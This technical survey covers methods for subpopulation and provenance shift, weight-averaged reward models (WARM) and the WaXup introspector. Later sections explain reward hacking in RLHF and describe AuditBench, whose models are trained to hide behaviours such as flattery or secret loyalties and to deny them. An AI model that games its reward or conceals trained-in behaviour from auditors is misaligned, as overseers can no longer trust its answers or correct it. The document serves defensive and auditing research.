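SubpopBench also repeats the comparison with group labels only in the validation data, and with no group labels. The next table averages worst-group accuracy over nine datasets. It leaves out MIMICNotes, CXRMultisite and Living17 because the benchmark's summary uses other scores for them.

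| Group labels available | ERM | Mixup | LISA | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | 64.7 | 64.7 | 74.6 | 73.8 |
| Validation only | 63.2 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 67.9 |
| None | 62.3 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 67.0 |

Without group labels in training, LISA's scores were identical to mixup's on every dataset, including the standard deviations. The benchmark's LISA apparently becomes vanilla mixup in this setting, so its lower rank doesn't measure the effect of selective pairing.

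The first row has an advantage because Yang and colleagues chose its models by their accuracy on the test set. Mixup, which does not use training group labels, scored only 2.4 points higher in the first row than in the second. LISA scored 12.3 points higher, so most of its improvement probably came from the labels.

Group labels in the validation data mattered much less. Without them, Yang and colleagues chose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst *class*. Across the 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy under this rule was on average 2.4 points lower than with the best possible choice. Choosing by overall accuracy lowered it by 10.2 points on average and by 30.9 on CheXpert.

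Resampling can still balance the classes when the groups are unknown. Resampling's five-point lead over mixup in the last row comes entirely from CelebA and CheXpert, where one class is much rarer than the other. On the remaining seven datasets, mixup scored about one point higher on average.

### Provenance shift

In a *provenance shift*, the relation between the source of the data and the label changes. Tan and colleagues define it as

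$$P_{\text{train}}(Y\mid Z)\neq P_{\text{test}}(Y\mid Z),$$

where $Z$ is the source and $Y$ the label. One example is the substance-abuse classifier for notes from two sites, one of which later changed how it selected notes.

A model that relies on style $s$ first infers the source and then applies that source's outcome rate:

$$P(y\mid s)=\sum_z P(y\mid z)\,P(z\mid s).$$

Suppose the outcome rate is 0.2 in source A and 0.8 in source B, and a note's style suggests a 90% probability that it came from source A. The model predicts an outcome probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. If the two rates swap, the correct probability becomes 0.74, but the model still predicts 0.26.

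DeconDTN-Toolkit, which builds on DomainBed and SubpopBench, creates this swap by subsampling. Tan and colleagues measure the relation by

$$\log_{10}\alpha=\log_{10}\frac{P(Y=1\mid Z=1)}{P(Y=1\mid Z=0)}.$$

The correlation between outcome and source is −0.6 in training, which makes the outcome about four times as common in one source as in the other. In the OOD test it is +0.6, which reverses the relation. Each class and each source makes up half the data throughout.

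For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings with BERT and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. They then repeated the training with five random seeds. For each seed, they also drew a new subsample and used it for every algorithm.

### How LISA balances the sources

With outcome rates of 0.2 and 0.8, the four combinations of source and label have these shares:

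| | A, positive | A, negative | B, positive | B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| LISA's partners, either rule | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| First examples and partners together | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reversed test data | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The same-label rule pairs a positive note from A with a positive note from B, while the same-source rule pairs it with a negative note from A. Both rules always pair a rare group with a common one, so all four groups end up with equal shares, whereas vanilla mixup keeps the original shares.

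Upsampling and downsampling reach the same balance without mixing. They change the weight of each combination by the factor

$$\frac{P(Y)P(Z)}{P(Y,Z)},$$

which is 2.5 for the rare groups and 0.625 for the common ones. Upsampling repeats rare examples, so each appears four times as often as a common one. Downsampling instead discards common examples until every group is as small as the rarest, which here removes 60% of the training data.

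### Results on six text datasets

Three of the datasets have two actual sources. SHAC contains clinical notes from two institutions, labeled by whether they mention drug abuse. MIMIC-Location covers emergency and other admissions, and the task is to predict death in hospital. HateSpeech combines synthetic text with posts from a white supremacist forum. In the other three datasets, an attribute takes the place of the source: the patient's sex in MIMIC-SubpopBench, whether the text is fiction in MultiNLI, and whether a comment mentions Black people in CivilComments.

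The table gives worst-group OOD accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over five seeds.

| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | LISA | Upsampling | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | 83 ± 3 | 84 ± 3 | 87 ± 4 | 87 ± 2 | 87 ± 2 |
| MIMIC-Location | 37 ± 6 | 37 ± 4 | 42 ± 5 | 47 ± 4 | 47 ± 5 |
| HateSpeech | 51 ± 5 | 52 ± 3 | 56 ± 3 | 58 ± 4 | 61 ± 5 |
| **Average, sources** | 57 | 58 | 62 | 64 | 65 |
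| MIMIC-SubpopBench | 28 ± 2 | 29 ± 2 | 47 ± 2 | 46 ± 3 | 51 ± 5 |
| MultiNLI | 36 ± 5 | 36 ± 5 | 64 ± 1 | 56 ± 2 | 63 ± 0 |
| CivilComments | 51 ± 5 | 53 ± 6 | 67 ± 5 | 67 ± 3 | 72 ± 2 |
| **Average, attributes** | 38 | 39 | 60 | 56 | 62 |

Mixup never beat ERM by more than two points. LISA gained four or five points on each source dataset, which is between one and two standard errors, and 16 to 28 points on the attribute datasets. Downsampling did at least as well as LISA on every dataset except MultiNLI, where it was one point behind.

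Balancing the groups explains most of this pattern. LISA, upsampling and downsampling all equalise the groups and did much better than ERM on the attribute datasets, while mixup, which does not, gained almost nothing. Over all six datasets, LISA averaged 60.5%, upsampling 60.2% and downsampling 63.5%.

The search chose mixing parameters of about 0.1 or 0.2 for LISA on the attribute datasets, which also suggests that mixing contributed little there. With 0.2, about 58% of the blends are at least 95% one original example, and with 0.1, about 75% are. LISA was therefore often close to training on balanced but unmixed text. The share of same-source pairs varied from 0 on MIMIC-Location to 1 on SHAC, but the group arithmetic is the same at any share.

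LISA's eight-point lead over upsampling on MultiNLI is too large to be chance. Mixing might explain the lead by reducing overfitting to repeated examples, but downsampling reached almost the same accuracy as LISA without mixing. The comparison did not include the unmixed control from *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, which would separate the effect of mixing from that of sampling.

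Balancing did not make the models much better at recognising the outcome within a group. Tan and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones. When all test examples in the attribute datasets were ranked together, ERM averaged 0.51, compared with 0.69 for LISA and 0.71 for downsampling. When examples were ranked separately for each value of the attribute, ERM averaged 0.69, LISA 0.71 and downsampling 0.69. ERM's main error was therefore scoring one group too high relative to the other. A separate decision threshold for each group might correct this, but it requires knowing the group at test time, which the benchmark does not allow.

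### Why ID accuracy did not predict OOD accuracy

Across the five runs on each source dataset, ID worst-group accuracy did not reliably predict OOD worst-group accuracy. Runs with similar ID scores had very different OOD scores. Five runs are a small sample for estimating a correlation, but there is a reason to expect this result in how the benchmark appears to define its groups.

Reversing the relation between source and label changes the sizes of the four groups, but not a fixed model's expected accuracy within each. The lowest of the four accuracies should therefore stay about the same. Tan and colleagues found large drops, so their "groups" are probably the two whole sources, whose label mix changes.

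Suppose one model relies on the source and is right on 90% of examples from the groups that were common in training and 40% of examples from the rare ones. Its accuracy on each source is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80% in-distribution but 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50% on the reversed data. A second model ignores the source and is right on 70% of examples from every group. We would choose the first model if we validated by source, although the second is 20 points more accurate on the reversed data. If we validated on the worst of the four combinations, we would choose the second model, because its accuracy there is 70% and the first model's is 40%.

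Tan and colleagues chose both hyperparameters and checkpoints by ID worst-group accuracy, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage. But better selection would probably not have eliminated ERM's drop in accuracy, since even its best checkpoint on the reversed data fell well short of its ID accuracy.

The strength of the test relation was a much better predictor. As Tan and colleagues varied $\log_{10}\alpha$ from −1 to 1, this strength explained 86% to 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy on the source datasets. Much of this follows from the changing mix of easy and hard groups, but a hospital could still test a model on several artificial mixes before deployment to estimate how much accuracy it would lose if outcome rates changed.

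The experiments used only one training correlation, in one direction, with balanced classes and a single language model. In a hospital where the outcome is rare, downsampling to the smallest group could leave very little training data.

### Evidence for mixing across domains

Tan and colleagues describe InterpoLL (Korakakis and colleagues, 2025) as mixup between domains and report that it consistently improved results on minority groups in language tasks. The gains appeared in encoders such as BERT, decoders such as GPT-2, and encoder-decoder models. Mixing may therefore be useful beyond the one architecture in DeconDTN-Toolkit's experiments. But InterpoLL also gives minority examples extra influence, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from blending. A comparison with downsampling under the same reversal of sources would be a stronger test.

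## Weight averaging in language models: reward models and auditing tools

Researchers have also applied weight averaging and mixup to large language models. WARM averages the weights of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. WaXup applies the mixup formula to the weights of whole models to train a tool that describes what a model learned in fine-tuning. Both methods beat their original baselines, but later tests of averaged reward models were less favourable.

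### Why reward models face a distribution shift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. The model first learns from example answers. It then generates pairs of answers, and people choose the better one in each pair. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

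If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the reward model predicts that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}.$$

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Training raises the predicted probability of the choices people made.

The comparisons stay fixed, but the language model changes with every update, so the reward model soon has to score text unlike anything in its training data. More comparisons of the same kind may not help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the best fit to the first language model's answers generally differs from the best fit to a later one's, even with unlimited data.

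Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can learn only a linear relation between length and quality. If the starting model's answers are 50 to 150 words long, "longer is better" is correct for every comparison between them. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards 500 words, and past 200 words the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

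This is a case of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets high scores without giving better answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers as typical signs. The usual defence is a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, but a strong penalty also limits how much the model can improve.

### How WARM averages reward models

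Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) introduced weight averaged reward models in *WARM*. The method is essentially DiWA applied to reward models. It averages the weights from several runs that fine-tune the same pretrained language model on the same comparisons. The runs differ in data order, learning rate and dropout rate, and can also start from different checkpoints of the first training stage, which makes them more diverse. Reinforcement learning then has to run only one reward model, instead of all six in an ensemble of six.

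Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging checkpoints from a single run, as SWA does, but this was less accurate. On DomainBed, by contrast, averaging within a single run had given most of the gain.

The WARM paper tested weight averaging on summaries of Reddit posts. A large language model, PaLM-L, chose the better summary in each training pair in place of human labellers. The out-of-distribution test had 92,000 comparisons of summaries from other language models. Averaging the weights of two reward models raised accuracy on this test by less than a percentage point, and prediction ensembles did about as well. All results were between 75.8% and 76.5%.

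### Tests with corrupted labels

Preference labels are often inconsistent. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. To simulate this, Ramé and colleagues swapped the labels of 25% of the training pairs.

The reward models reproduced the wrong choice for a little under half of the swapped pairs. The weight average did so less often than the ensemble, so it had memorised fewer errors. It was also slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs. It was more accurate on the OOD comparisons, but the OOD accuracies of the two runs and their combinations differed by less than a point.

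To explain the difference, they extend Lin and colleagues' model of a feature selector and a classifier. If a fraction $p$ of the runs learns a feature, a large ensemble gives that feature a weight proportional to $p$, while a weight average gives it a weight proportional to $p^2$. Suppose every run learns to check whether a summary covers the main point, and one run in five also learns a quirk that helps it memorise wrong labels. If the two features are otherwise equally strong, the quirk has a fifth as much influence as the check in the ensemble, but only a twenty-fifth as much in the weight average.

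As with DiWA, averaging does not remove a shortcut that every run learns. Ramé and colleagues give the example of relying on summary length.

### The 79.4% win rate

The benefit was much clearer in reinforcement learning than in the accuracy tests. Ramé and colleagues tracked training with a larger, separately pretrained reward model as a control. The control score first rose and then collapsed, which indicates reward hacking. Averaging more reward models gave higher scores and delayed the collapse, though the peak was no higher with ten models than with six. Even with two models, weight averaging clearly beat an ensemble. They did not test larger ensembles because of the resources required.

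The best-known result comes from comparing summaries from two language models. One was trained for 3,500 steps with an average of six reward models, and the other for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. PaLM-L preferred the first model's summaries 79.4% of the time.

PaLM-L had also labelled the training comparisons, so the win rate measures how well the language model learned PaLM-L's preferences, including any biases. The result is good evidence that WARM reduces the exploitation of errors specific to one reward model, but weaker evidence that people would prefer the summaries, and it covers only one task.

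### What later studies found

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used WARM as a baseline in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. Their method, EPPO, lowers the reward when the language model's last layer shrinks its input by a different amount than it did before reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of comparisons, judged by GPT-4, that EPPO won and lost against each alternative with Llama3-8B; the rest were ties.

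| Alternative to EPPO | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 76–7 | 78–10 | 68–12 | 66–13 |
| One reward model + KL penalty | 59–11 | 46–21 | 51–20 | 57–18 |
| Ensemble, mean score | 64–9 | 66–11 | 57–16 | 52–20 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 48–15 | 63–13 | 45–23 | 56–18 |
| WARM | 56–11 | 57–15 | 53–19 | 43–23 |

WARM lost to EPPO in every comparison, but by less than a single reward model or an ordinary ensemble did. The simple KL penalty came closer to EPPO than WARM did on harmlessness, while WARM came closer on summaries. These comparisons are indirect because the table has no head-to-head results between WARM and the other baselines.

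Averaging did less well in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), which repeated RLHF over four rounds. After each round, the researchers collected new comparisons and trained a new reward model. Averaging the weights of all the reward models so far was no better overall than using only the latest one. Retraining on the pooled comparisons from every round worked best.

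Unlike WARM, this method averaged reward models trained on different data. The models were also small, with only 70 million parameters. When Wolf and colleagues used reward models with 160 million parameters, ensembles came close to the pooled-data result.

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) apply the variance formula from the DiWA analysis to averaged scores. If the errors of six reward models have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, averaging the six reduces error variance only as much as averaging about 1.7 independent models would, and no number of such models does better than two independent ones. The scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If all six overrate long answers by the same amount, their scores look the same as they would if long answers were better.

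The problem also grows with optimisation. If one picks the best-scoring of $K$ answers, the bound on how much its score overstates its quality is a constant plus a term proportional to $\sqrt{\log K}$. Going from 10 to 1,000 answers raises that term by about 73%.

Reward hacking remains common in current reward models. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models on pairs of a good answer and an answer that exploits a typical weakness. The models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average. On one type of pair, one model did so only 21% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance.

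Other methods deal with the shift more directly by updating the reward model as the language model changes. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the old comparisons but give more weight to answers that the current language model is likely to write. If the language model is now twice as likely to write each answer in a pair, that pair counts four times as much. This improved on standard RLHF for summaries and chatbot answers and needed no new labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to unlabelled answers from the current language model.

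### How WaXup mixes models

Fine-tuning can give a model behaviours that its users do not know about. An *introspector* is a small set of extra weights that, when added to a fine-tuned model, trains it to describe what it learned. One introspector can serve many models that share the same pretrained base. Its training data consist of fine-tuned models $\theta_i$, questions $x_i$ such as "What task have you been finetuned on?" and correct answers $y_i$. Training finds the introspector $\tau$ that minimises the average loss

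$$\ell(\theta_i+\tau,\,x_i,\,y_i).$$

Here each fine-tuned model is an input, so a distribution shift occurs when the test models come from a different kind of fine-tuning. Training models are also expensive to produce, and the introspector quickly memorises a small set of them. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) create more inputs by averaging pairs of fine-tuned models:

$$\tilde\theta=\lambda\theta_i+(1-\lambda)\theta_j.$$

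This method averages the weights of two models, much as mixup averages the pixels of two images. It relies on linear mode connectivity, which makes the averaged model likely to show some of each model's behaviour if both have the same base.

The answers are text, which cannot be averaged like class labels. Boëlle and colleagues therefore use one of two targets. The *weighted* target keeps both answers and averages their losses:

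$$\lambda\,\ell(\tilde\theta+\tau,x_i,y_i)+(1-\lambda)\,\ell(\tilde\theta+\tau,x_i,y_j).$$

If a mixture is 70% Star Wars fan and 30% chess fan, the answer "Star Wars" gets 70% of the weight in the loss. For single-token answers, this is exactly the mixup loss. The *combined* target is one new description of both behaviours, written by another language model, and it worked better for long descriptions of complex behaviours.

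The fine-tuned models differ from their base by low-rank adapters, which store each weight change as a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. WaXup averages these products rather than averaging $B$ and $A$ separately. For example, if the matrices were single numbers, $B=A=1$ and $B=A=-1$ would both give a change of 1, so the average change is 1. Averaging the factors first would give $B=A=0$, and so a change of 0.

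### Hidden topics and language tasks

The first test used 4,760 models that answered as fans of some topic when the prompt contained a trigger. The introspector trained on 4,660 of them and had to name the topics of the other 100. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. All the training models had adapters of rank 1, the smallest size. On test models of the same rank, WaXup raised the average grade from 4.73 to 4.76. On test models of ranks 2 to 64, the gains were between 0.03 and 0.10. The baseline was already near the maximum, so there was little room to improve.

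The second test covered 987 language tasks, such as translation and classification. The 90 test models had learned tasks whose descriptions also occurred in the introspector's training, but from different examples. This tests whether the introspector can identify a task from its training in a new model, not whether it can describe a new task.

Boëlle and colleagues also tried two simpler ways to vary the training models. One added random noise to every weight change, with a standard deviation of 1% or 10% of that change. The other multiplied all of a model's weight changes by one random factor between 0.7 and 1.3. The table gives average grades for a one-billion-parameter model, after training on adapters of rank 16. The WaXup row uses ratios drawn from a Beta(0.2, 0.2) distribution.

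| Training | Test rank 1 | Test rank 16 | Test rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.63 |
| Noise, 10% | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.66 |
| Random rescaling | 4.68 | 4.80 | 4.79 |
| WaXup | 4.82 | 4.87 | 4.89 |

WaXup clearly beat the baseline at every rank, but mostly because it was better in general. The baseline performed no worse when the rank changed, and WaXup's gain at the training rank (0.23) was about as large as at the other two (0.19 and 0.26). A four-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with gains of 0.30 to 0.33.

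Tests that change the learning rate and training length are better evidence of robustness. Boëlle and colleagues report that these changes reduced accuracy, and that WaXup recovered more of the lost accuracy than the baseline as they added training models. At the learning rate closest to the original, the two methods improved at a similar pace.

Adding noise had almost no effect, so varying the inputs is not enough by itself, though stronger noise might give a different result. Rescaling achieved about 70% of WaXup's gain at rank 16 and 60% at rank 64, but only about a quarter at rank 1. Much of WaXup's gain may therefore come from learning that a behaviour can be present at different strengths. WaXup also varies strength, because a mixture with $\lambda=0.7$ contains the two models' changes at 70% and 30% strength.

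### AuditBench and the limits of recombination

AuditBench is a harder test. It has 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours that they are trained to hide, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Each model learned its behaviour from either transcripts or synthetic documents, and was then trained not to confess it with either supervised fine-tuning or KTO, which uses desirable and undesirable examples.

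The introspector was trained on 520 other models. WaXup added equal mixtures of pairs of these models, each with a combined description, and the mixtures made up as much as 75% of the training inputs. A language model grades the answers to 50 questions, and the score is the share it marks correct. An answer counts as correct if it identifies the hidden behaviour or would point an auditor in the right direction without naming it.

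WaXup raised the score by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%. These figures imply a rise from about 15% to 20%, so about four out of five answers still failed. The gain varied a lot between versions.

| Behaviour learned from | Trained not to confess by | Gain, in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Supervised fine-tuning | +5.1 | 28% |
| Transcripts | KTO | +7.3 | 44% |
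| Synthetic documents | Supervised fine-tuning | +3.7 | 19% |
| Synthetic documents | KTO | +0.36 | 4.4% |

In the hardest version, the baseline introspector was barely better than no introspector. Boëlle and colleagues suspect that the models in this version are too different from the training models for mixing to help.

The baseline peaked after about 300 training steps and then declined slightly, while WaXup kept improving for much longer. The 4.7-point difference is between their two peaks on AuditBench. Picking the peaks by their AuditBench scores is a form of oracle selection that would not be possible for an unknown model. Without it, the difference could be larger, since training the baseline for too long would give a worse result.

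Rescaling prevented the baseline's decline but did not raise its peak. Combining models therefore matters more here than on the language tasks. However, WaXup also adds 16,778 new descriptions, and the experiment does not separate their effect from the effect of averaging weights.

Boëlle and colleagues note that interpolation only recombines the behaviours in the training models. Averaging a model that flatters its users and a model that opposes AI regulation gives the introspector a new combination to describe, but no example of a secret loyalty. They therefore see WaXup as an addition to a larger and more varied set of fine-tuned models, not a replacement for one.
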